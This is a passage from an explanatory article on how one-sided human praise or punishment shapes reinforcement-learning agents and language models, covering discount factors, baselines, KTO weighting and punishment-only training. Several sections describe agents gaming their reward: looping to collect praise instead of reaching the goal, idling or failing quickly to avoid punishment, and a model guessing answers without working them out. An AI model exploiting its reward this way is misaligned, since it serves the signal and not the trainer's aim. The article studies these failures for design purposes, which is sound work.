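Trainers can prevent this without praising every step, since a single reward of 1 for finishing the job raises the job's value from −0.5 to 0.5. Punishing slightly more than 10% of idle steps would also work. The risk is greatest when idleness looks harmless, as when a robot vacuum sits on its dock and its owner assumes it has finished.

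An agent can also reduce its total punishment by failing quickly. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step, the goal is 19 steps away, a pit is five steps away, and reaching either one ends the episode. Walking to the goal scores −19, and falling into the pit scores −5. Knox and Stone tested people with a maze in which the pit was likewise closer to the start than the goal was. They argued that a trainer who gave only punishment would probably teach the robot to keep falling into the pit.

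They did not report how often this happened, and their other results suggest the opposite. When reaching the goal or the pit ended the episode, the robots that planned most thoroughly tended to do better with harsher trainers. The correlation between success and the ratio of reward to punishment was −0.43, although with 16 trainers it was only marginally significant (p = 0.099). In a maze with no pit, constant punishment can even teach well, because the robot can stop it only by reaching the goal.

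The idle robot and the robot in the pit are therefore predictions from arithmetic, and these experiments did not show human trainers producing either. The large losses that Ramesh and colleagues reported came from simulated trainers. The closest case with real feedback comes from Liu and colleagues, whose chatbot got worse at harder requests after they trained it on users' mostly negative messages. They did not test whether a better balance of praise and criticism would have prevented this.

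### When finishing the task costs the agent reward

Too much praise creates the opposite problem. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal but only −0.5 for each step back, perhaps because going back seems a minor fault. A step forward followed by a step back then earns a net 0.5, which makes the pair a positive circuit.

How attractive the circuit is depends on the discount factor. Imagine an agent next to the goal, where one more step earns 1 and ends the task. If it instead steps back and forward forever, its return is

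−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²).

| Discount factor γ | Return from entering the goal | Return from stepping back and forward forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

When γ is above about 0.82, the agent earns more by never reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to make the reward for entering the goal almost 25 times the reward for an ordinary step. The trainer could also remove the circuit by giving −1 for a step back, so that the two steps cancel out.

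Experts make the same mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they added a reward that seemed reasonable, the program rode in a loop and collected it repeatedly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that gets a bonus each time it reaches the ball. These bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

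In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. A designer can assign a number, called a potential, to each state and add the change in potential to the agent's reward at each move. Without discounting, these changes cancel out around any loop, so the agent gains nothing by going round. No other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the task. The trainer's +1 and −0.5 cannot be changes in potential, because the agent gains 0.5 while ending up where it started.

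Circuits can become less rewarding as trainers get used to good work. Ho and colleagues also had 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days. By the last day, the lap through the garden earned an average of 0.67, compared with 1.2 when people gave feedback on separate dogs, and 24 of the 37 trainers still gave it a positive total. In the longer experiment, after seven days of perfect behaviour, the lap earned 0.19, which was not significantly different from 0. Trainers who stop praising routine work may therefore make circuits less attractive, but they also make idleness more attractive.

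Being better at maximising reward can be a disadvantage, as it was for the dogs that learned from people's marks. In the first of those experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people had less success training dogs that planned ahead using a map of the garden than dogs that learned by trial and error. People also gave the planners slightly more praise for moves along the path, which would have increased the reward for looping.

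All these dogs could learn the task from feedback. A simulated trainer taught every type by punishing steps into the garden and steps backwards, and saving a large reward for entering the house, whereas people praised the steps on the way.

### How far ahead a robot should look

The fullest study of this problem is Knox and Stone's 2014 article, which reports six experiments. They had noticed that programmers who write reward rules rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, whereas systems that learned from people had mostly used lower ones. Cobot used 0.7, Sophie's Kitchen 0.75, and TAMER 0. If people's praise creates circuits, that would explain why agents with low discount factors had worked.

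In one experiment, researchers took the rewards that 19 people had given while training a TAMER agent to drive the mountain car. They fitted a model to each person's rewards, then trained new agents to maximise the predicted reward over 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps each. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, the agents trained on all 19 models ended up never reaching the top of the hill. With γ = 0.99, the same was true for 18 of the 19 models. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted reward but drove worse. All five of the γ = 1 agents that the researchers watched were going round in circuits.

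However, the trainers had given their marks to an agent with γ = 0. They might have marked a far-sighted agent differently once they saw it driving back and forth.

The maze experiment allowed for this, because people trained each robot while it was using its own discount factor. The robots predicted their trainer's marks, as TAMER does, but also planned ahead. They recalculated the values of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, so at any moment they came close to maximising the predicted marks. If a robot failed, it was probably because failing scored better than succeeding under its trainer's marks.

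Success fell sharply as the discount factor rose. The group sizes and significance tests imply the following numbers of robots that reached the goal all five times:

- 10 of 10 with γ = 0
- 7 of 8 with γ = 0.7
- 5 of 10 with γ = 0.9
- 1 of 7 with γ = 1

Knox and Stone found that 35 of the 42 trainers had created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who gave more punishment than reward. A trainer can be harsh overall and still leave a loop with net reward in part of the maze, because a loop's total depends only on the marks for the steps in it.

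### Making the goal a new beginning

The results changed when reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start without ending the task. The goal was then reached five times by 14 of 20 robots with γ = 0.9 and 19 of 23 with γ = 0.99. Even with γ = 1, which is usually unsuitable for an endless task, 12 of 23 did so. Except at γ = 1, the discount factor made no clear difference to success.

The earlier example shows why. If the task ends at the goal, the robot stops earning praise when it arrives. If the task continues, the robot can follow the right route again and earn +1 for every step. Stepping back and forth earns only 0.5 every two steps, an average of 0.25 per step. With γ = 0.99, repeating the route is worth 100 and stepping back and forth about 25, so the robot maximises its reward by doing what the trainer wants. But if the trainer rewards any step along the path, whichever way the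 robot is going, stepping back and forth is worth just as much as following the route.

Making a robot short-sighted is a simpler way to avoid circuits, but the robot then learns less about the purpose of the task. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the goal five times and started them from ten squares off the usual route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten squares. The researchers then blocked the usual route near the goal. Nine of those 19 robots found another way, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. Some of the difference between discount factors in the first test may be because the robots had explored different parts of the maze during training.

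### Why praise still caused trouble

Planning through a whole maze is practical only if the maze is small. In their next experiment, Knox and Stone gave some robots a planner that mostly updated the values of squares near the robot, as many common algorithms do. All the robots had γ = 0.99. In the version without an ending, the robots with this local planner averaged 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the robots that planned through the whole maze, and were much less likely to reach it ten times.

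The researchers suspect that general positivity caused the problem again, but for a different reason. The robots started with a value of 0 for every square. If a robot expects to receive 0.5 per step by staying in a familiar area, it will value that area at about 50 when γ = 0.99. Squares it has not considered still have a value of 0, including those next to the goal. It therefore stays where it has already received praise. The trainer can give feedback only on what the robot does, so they cannot tell it that the squares near the goal are better.

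For robots with the local planner, letting the episode continue after the robot reached the goal did not clearly improve overall success, but it may have made good behaviour more stable. Some robots completed the route in the fewest possible steps during their first five trips. Of these, 7 of 9 later relapsed when the goal ended the episode, compared with 4 of 11 when it did not. With so few robots, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

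The mountain car task gave a clearer result when the researchers removed its ending and reused the feedback they had already collected. Agents reached the top sooner than before at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps on average at 0.99, but they still did badly above 0.9. They did best at 0.7, though not significantly better than at 0.

The maze with the pit produced similar results. Robots that planned thoroughly did much better when neither the goal nor the pit ended the task. When both did, robots with the local planner were more likely to succeed than the thorough planners. Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to find the circuits. This fits the virtual dog result, where agents that planned ahead also did worse.

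### Simulated praise in Wumpus World

Eggers and colleagues tested the effect of praise on a TAMER agent in a small simulation, alongside their study of cute robots. The agent moved around Wumpus World, a grid with holes, a monster and a treasure chest, and received positive or negative feedback after every move. They compared this agent with a modified version that sometimes turned praise into punishment when too much of the praise conflicted with the task's reward.

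With 50% positive feedback, the modified agent earned higher returns than ordinary TAMER and earned its first positive return in the sixth episode. With 67% positive feedback, the ordinary agent never earned a return above −18. The modified agent did, but it had not reached 0 after ten episodes. When the feedback was always correct, the two agents earned identical returns.

These results are weak evidence that praise itself caused the failure. A fixed share of positive marks does not show how many were wrong, and an agent that learns from wrong marks will do badly whether they are mostly praise or mostly blame. A better comparison would give one agent mistaken praise and another the same amount of mistaken punishment. Eggers and colleagues also acknowledge having little time for testing.

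An ordinary TAMER agent ignores future rewards, but it can still get stuck in a loop if the trainer praises the wrong move in each of several squares, because nothing makes it try a different move.

### Actions the agent never tries again

Punishment makes an agent try something different, so a harsh trainer can help it explore. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, discuss a proof that adding rewards based on a potential is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. In an endless task, the simplest such reward is a constant. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, subtracting 0.4 from every reward has the same effect on the learner's choices as starting all its estimates 4 points higher. Whatever the learner tries then turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it has not tried. A constant bonus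 has the opposite effect, which is why the robots in the maze stayed where they had received praise.

Moving on from a punished action is useful if the action was wrong. But if the trainer punished a good action by mistake, the agent may abandon it and never learn that it was good, because the trainer has no further chance to reward it. Mistaken rewards tend to get corrected, because the agent repeats the action and the trainer can then punish it.

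A trainer with a negativity bias makes this much more likely. Suppose a robot can either do a right action or stand idle, and nobody marks idleness, so its value stays at 0. The robot keeps doing the right action until the average of its marks falls below 0, and then stands idle for good. Let the trainer have a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and misjudge 8.5% of actions, as Loftin and colleagues estimated for their volunteers. Each time the robot does the right action, the chances are

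- 0.915 × 0.1 = 9.2% for a reward, and
- 0.085 × 0.9 = 7.7% for a punishment.

Rewards are slightly more likely than punishments, so the robot would do better to continue. But there is a 46% chance that the first feedback it receives is a punishment, and then it gives up. With an even-handed trainer who makes mistakes at the same rate, the chance is 8.5%. The biased trainer rewards the action so rarely that their occasional mistakes make up nearly half of the feedback on it.

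Random moves would let the robot try the action again, but progress could be slow. If it has four actions and picks one at random on 10% of its steps, it will return to the abandoned action about once every 40 steps. It would need about 11 tries on average to receive a single reward for that action, or roughly 440 steps. The longest training sessions in the maze experiments lasted 450 steps. A real trainer might also punish some of the robot's other random moves as new mistakes.

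## Turning one-sided feedback into a training signal

A harsh trainer can lead a robot to abandon a good action or stop working, partly because the algorithm treats all feedback as accurate. Programmers can change how the algorithm uses the feedback, or ask trainers for a different kind. Which change helps depends on how much the robot can learn from a punishment and what it does instead of the punished action.

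### What a punishment can teach

Suppose a robot faces ten buttons and doesn't know which one is right. Feedback that narrows N equally likely possibilities to M carries log₂(N/M) bits of information. A reward for pressing the right button leaves one possibility, so it carries log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. A punishment for pressing a wrong button leaves nine, so it carries only log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits.

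Later punishments give more information because fewer buttons are left. When only two remain, ruling one out gives one bit. Punishments for all nine wrong buttons add up to the same 3.3 bits as the single reward, so a trainer who never praises can still teach the right button, though the agent may make up to nine mistakes first.

These figures hold only if the trainer is always right. If the trainer misjudges 8.5% of presses, as Loftin and colleagues estimated for their volunteers, a rewarded button has only a 54% chance of being correct. A reward then carries about 0.9 bits of information, and a punishment about 0.1.

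Punishments become more informative than rewards once the robot is competent, because they are then rarer. If the robot assigns 90% probability to one button and divides the rest equally among the other nine, a punishment for pressing the likeliest button provides 3.3 bits. The robot still needs another 3.2 bits to choose among the remaining nine. A trainer who says "no, press the seventh" provides both amounts, about 6.5 bits in total. For a beginner, which assigns all ten buttons equal probability, the same sentence provides 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 for a bare "no".

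*Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023) provides some evidence that agents learn more from corrections than from rewards and punishments. Its system, ICREATe, accepts both; to correct the agent, the trainer takes over and shows it what to do. Celemin and Kober tested the system with simulated trainers who were wrong 40% of the time. Agents that received only corrections scored 16.4 in the game Pong and 99.5 in the racing game Enduro. When half of the feedback consisted of rewards and punishments, they scored 4.9 and 57.7. In a pole-balancing task with only two actions, the results were almost the same (189 and 193), as expected, because telling an agent that one of two actions is wrong also tells it which one is right.

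These corrections were demonstrations. A correction in words carries the same information only if the learner understands it. Chatbots usually do, but simple robots do not.

ICREATe can also learn from punishments alone, and Celemin and Kober designed it partly for trainers who forget to praise. When a trainer punishes one of four actions, the system trains the policy towards a target that favours the other three equally. After enough punishments, the right action becomes the most likely. This rule is sensible for a robot with no prior information about the alternatives, but a language model already has a strong prior over them.

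### Where the freed probability goes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Punishing an answer lowers the scores of its tokens, so other tokens must become more likely.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out how punishing one token changes the scores of all tokens. If the punished token had probability π, its score falls in proportion to π(1 − π). The score of every other token v rises in proportion to π × π(v), where π(v) is the probability of v, so likely alternatives gain the most.

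For example, suppose Alice has three apples, buys two and gives one away, and the model answers that she has 5. With an update much larger than real training would use, the probabilities might change as follows:

| Next token | Before | After punishing "5" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15% |
| 4 (correct) | 40% | 75% |
| 6 | 9% | 9% |
| banana | 1% | 0.9% |

The feedback did not identify 4 as the correct answer, but the model already gave 4 the highest probability among the alternatives. If it had given 6 a probability of 40% and 4 a probability of 9%, the same punishment would have raised 6 to 75% and left the correct answer at 9%. The model would then need further punishments to lower the probability of 6.

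*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues from this mechanism that negative feedback is structurally better than positive feedback. It claims that people can enumerate errors, whereas good answers depend on context and vary continuously. The claim about errors is doubtful, because even an arithmetic question has infinitely many wrong answers. Punishment is effective because the model already assigns a low probability to most wrong answers.

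The form of the penalty also affects how much each token's score changes. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, a token with a probability of 99% receives an update proportional to 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. This protects ordinary spelling and punctuation that appear in a wrong answer. An older penalty, −log(1 − π), changes the same token's score in proportion to 0.99, about a hundred times as much. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that the older penalty can destabilise training and make a model forget how to use punctuation.

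### Training on punishments alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how far punishment alone can take a model. They had language models solve 7,500 mathematics problems, eight times each per round, while a program checked the final answers. One version learned only from correct answers, another only from wrong ones, and others from both. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved on one try or at least once in 256 tries:

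| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Punishments only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (a standard algorithm, PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Punishment alone produced nearly all of the improvement in solving MATH problems on a single try. It also kept the model's answers varied, so the model still solved as many problems in 256 tries as it had before training. Rewards made the model repeat solutions that had already worked. The AIME results are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

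An automatic checker that punishes every wrong answer and ignores every right one has a = 0 and b = 1, the most extreme negativity bias possible. This bias did little harm here, for reasons that may not apply to human trainers. The model had to answer every question, so it could not avoid punishment by doing nothing, as the robot with the five-step job could. The checker also rarely made mistakes. Suppose a model is right 76% of the time, and a person misjudges 8.5% of its answers and punishes every answer they think is wrong. Nearly a quarter of the punishments would then fall on correct answers.

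The result also depends on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). The mathematics model improved with punishment alone, though less than with both kinds of feedback. A second, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model, got worse with either kind alone. The third, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress with only punishments and eventually produced garbled characters. With only rewards, it learned to guess answers without working them out. Tang and colleagues also varied how much each kind of feedback counted in training the mathematics model, which did best on new problems when rewards counted half as much as punishments.

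Punishing a whole answer can also punish correct steps within it. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching an encyclopedia several times. If the final answer is wrong, the usual algorithm punishes every step. For one model, they estimated that 44% of the punished search steps were probably correct, because everything those steps retrieved had also turned up in successful attempts. Punishments outweighed rewards during almost all of the training, and the model's language collapsed 58 training steps into a 205-step run.

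Wu and colleagues reduce the punishment for a step according to the share of its documents that also appeared in successful attempts. If two of three did, the step receives a third of the punishment. For the final answer, they scale up the rewards until their total matches that of the punishments. With these changes and another that stopped the algorithm from marking a shared opening token, the model did not collapse, and its average score on seven tests rose from 49.2 to 56.7. Another method that prevented collapse reached 54.7. Because Wu and colleagues changed several things together, these scores do not show how much of the gain came from rebalancing.

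A thumbs-down on a long chatbot answer has the same weakness, since most of its sentences may be fine. *ResRL* (2026) proposes comparing the model's internal representations of right and wrong answers and punishing only what they do not share. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes findings by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors. In *BAPO* (2025), a training run that included more punishments for unlikely tokens performed worse and lost variety faster. In the apple example, punishing "banana" would free almost no probability, and most of that would go to the tokens that were already most likely.

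### Subtracting the average

A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from every mark before learning from it. The usual choice is the average mark. If an agent is right with probability p and a reward counts as +1, a punishment as −1 and silence as 0, the average is pa − (1 − p)b. Subtracting it gives

right action: a − [pa − (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a + b)

wrong action: −b − [pa − (1 − p)b] = −p(a + b).

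Only the sum a + b remains, so a trainer with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 teaches the same thing on average as one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, however often the agent is right. If the agent is right 90% of the time, a right action gets a value of 0.1 and a wrong one gets −0.9 with either trainer. These values follow the same pattern as the advantages that COACH assumes people give as feedback.

*Reward Centering* (2024) tested the idea in tasks that never end. The learner keeps a running average of its rewards and subtracts it from each new one. Adding a constant to every reward made standard methods perform much worse but did not affect the centred ones. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), centring raised the reward earned in simulated robot tasks by an average of 8.5% to 158%, depending on the setting. Programs gave the rewards, so these tests do not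 show how well centring works with a person whose habits change.

Centring does not help the idle robot, because it raises the value of standing still as much as the value of working. In a task that ends, changing the reward for every step can also change which route is best.

For language models, whether the baseline matters depends on which model wrote the answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the algorithm adds 1 to every mark. This addition makes each A in the training data raise A's score by 0.2 and each B lower it by 0.8. If the model has just written the answers, the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the constant makes no difference on average. If the answers come from an older model that gave A and B equally often, the average change is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, which moves the new model towards the older model's even split.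 Subtracting 1 would move it away from that split.

Feedback from chatbot users is usually old in this sense, because developers collect it long before they train on it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that a simple algorithm got substantially worse at school mathematics as its training data aged, and treats answers with negative rewards as the main danger. One solution, AsymRE, sets the baseline below the average reward so that good answers count for more. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to partly training the model to imitate the older answers, as in the example. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that the lower baseline makes the model more cautious about answers that are rare in the old data.

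But lowering the baseline is a bad idea if nearly all the old answers were bad. If two answers score −10 and −8, their average is −9, so the algorithm reinforces the −8 answer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this happening with deliberately bad samples. The model learned to produce answers that were bad but not the worst, and a higher baseline helped. A developer with mostly negative feedback therefore needs to know whether the answers were bad or users rarely praised good ones.

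### Giving scarce praise more weight

Another remedy is to make each reward count for more when there are few of them. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, without needing two answers to the same question. It works as follows:

1. For each answer, compute r, the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give it than a fixed reference model.
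2. Compare r with a reference point z₀, which estimates how far the new model has moved from the reference model overall.
3. Credit a good answer with λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) and a bad one with λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)), and adjust the model to increase the total credit.

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly the credit levels off. The model earns credit by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With n_D good examples and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it usually worked best to keep

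(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. For the 9 positive and 92 negative messages in the hand-labelled chatbot conversations, this means giving each positive one between 10 and 15 times the weight of a negative one.

To test the rule, they randomly discarded 90% of the good examples in a training set, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and gave each remaining good example a weight of 13.33. The resulting model still outperformed one trained on the complete set with DPO, a standard method for learning from comparisons. In a separate test on balanced data, halving the weight of good examples, so that bad ones counted for relatively more, reduced a model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling the weight also lowered the score, to 45.3.

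*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the method to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, and keeps its separate weights.

However, that test deleted good examples at random, so the remaining ones were a fair sample, whereas chatbot users choose what to praise. Some use praise to encourage a model that has started to comply with harmful requests, and giving such praise 13 times the weight would make the problem worse. KTO offers some protection because examples that are extremely hard or easy for the model to fit have little influence, but this can also make it ignore unusual examples that are correct.

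The weighting rule seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who got their best results by cutting the weight of rewards to a tenth. Zhu and colleagues' model learned from its own fresh answers, marked by an automatic checker, whereas KTO used a fixed collection of answers that the model might never have written. Punishing such an answer may do little to correct the model's own mistakes, while a good example gives it something to imitate. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest favouring bad examples when the main aim is to avoid harm, such as toxic language.

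### Rescaling each trainer's scores

When trainers give scores, the programmer can look for a separate zero point for each person. STEADY, which Yu and colleagues tried on robot ratings from online workers, starts by splitting a person's first 20 scores at their average into a high group and a low group. It then adds each new score to the group where it makes the two groups differ more. If a score could plausibly belong to either, the method moves borderline scores from one group to the other to separate the groups again. Finally, it gives more weight to scores far from the opposite group and less to those in between.

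Agents trained on scores rescaled for each person earned 4.2 points more on average than agents trained on good-or-bad labels from other workers, and 5.1 more than agents trained on raw scores minus 5. Rescaling makes sense because people use scores so differently. After correcting for the number of comparisons, a typical worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others.

STEADY always divides scores into a high group and a low group, even if everything the robot did was good. If someone gave only 8s, 9s and 10s, the 8s would probably count as punishments. STEADY can correct for a harsh scale, but it doesn't address silence, since the workers had to score every clip. If a trainer gives no score to routine work, there is nothing to rescale.

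### Asking which answer is better

Comparisons don't depend on where the zero point is, because only the difference between two answers' scores matters. But someone who would score two answers 9 and 8 is as likely to prefer the first as someone who would score them 2 and 1 (73% under the standard formula), so the comparison doesn't show whether either answer was any good.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Adding any constant to the scores of all answers to one question changes how much a person would value the answers, but not the predicted preferences or the best policy. Preferences therefore don't show how good the answers are overall. This doesn't matter if the learner only has to choose the best answer to a given question, but it does if the learner has to decide whether to answer at all, ask for clarification, or hand the task to a person.

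It also makes comparisons hard to turn back into rewards and punishments. In their main experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every preferred answer good and every rejected one bad. They call this assumption naive, but it worked well. In one test, replacing DPO with KTO on the same data raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5. Comparisons are therefore not always the better training signal, and they take more work to collect because somebody has to produce and read a second answer.

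One way to restore a zero point is to include doing nothing among the options. A robot vacuum's owner could say whether its latest attempt was better than staying on its dock. If so, the attempt would get a positive value, which would directly solve the problem of the idle robot. This follows from the formula, but none of the experiments here tested it.

### Recording silence and checking trainers

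All these methods use the feedback that people gave. To learn about the work that trainers ignored, a system has to log both their silence and whether they were watching. Loftin and colleagues have already shown with human trainers that records of silence can be useful, using algorithms that learn what each trainer's silence means. Celemin and Kober let trainers signal that they are busy or do not know whether the robot is right, so that the system does not treat either as approval, but did not test the two signals separately.

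The designer can then give unmarked work a small positive value. Suppose a robot gets 70% of its steps right, and its trainer rewards 10% of right steps (a = 0.1) and punishes 90% of wrong ones (b = 0.9). In 100 steps it receives 7 rewards, 27 punishments and 66 silences, 63 of which follow right steps. Each silence must be worth more than 20/66, or about 0.30, for working to score higher than standing idle. Once the robot is right 90% of the time, any positive value is enough. Silence while the robot stands idle must have a value of zero. Rewarding every unmarked step could also create a positive circuit, which a single reward for finishing the job would avoid.

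Celemin and Kober tested a more limited version. ICREATe shows a signal when the agent is unsure of its action, and if the trainer does not respond for about 1.3 seconds, it treats the action as approved. Fourteen people each trained a skier in a video game for ten minutes with this feature and ten minutes without it. With the feature, the skiers' average score improved from −7,752 to −7,034, and people gave about 11% less feedback. With simulated trainers, the feature helped in three games but slightly lowered the score in Pong when half of the feedback consisted of rewards and punishments. ICREATe uses approval as a label and does not add it up, so the test provides little evidence about the risk of positive circuits.

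Designers could also ask trainers to review a random sample of the work they left unmarked. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 jobs, 900 of them correctly, for the same harsh trainer. The trainer will leave about 820 unmarked, of which only 10 are wrong. Reviewing 41 of them, or 5%, would produce about 40 rewards, and the learner could count each one as 20 rewards. Marks that people give when prompted may be less reliable, as they seemed to be in Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop. Celemin and Kober's signals improved learning, but those signals drew attention to uncertain actions, which are more likely to be mistakes, so sampling routine successes for review remains untested.

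Finally, designers could measure each trainer's reward and punishment rates by mixing in recorded actions known to be right or wrong. If a trainer rewards 10% of the right ones and punishes 90% of the wrong ones, the learner can count a reward as 1/0.1 = 10 and a punishment as −1/0.9, or about −1.1. A right action is then worth 1 on average and a wrong one −1. But one mistaken reward cancels out nine punishments, and the weight is hard to estimate. With 50 right examples, a measured rate of 10% could easily reflect a true rate of 5% or 15%, for which the correct weight would be 20 or about 7.

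Loftin and colleagues' rat-chasing task shows that researchers can measure both rates when the right answers are known, but the team did not use those rates to reweight rewards and punishments in this way. Designers would also have to repeat the measurement, because a trainer's judgments can change. When Yu and colleagues showed workers the same 100 clips again without telling them, 15 of the 45 who used good-or-bad labels and 27 of the 45 who gave scores rated the clips significantly differently the second time.
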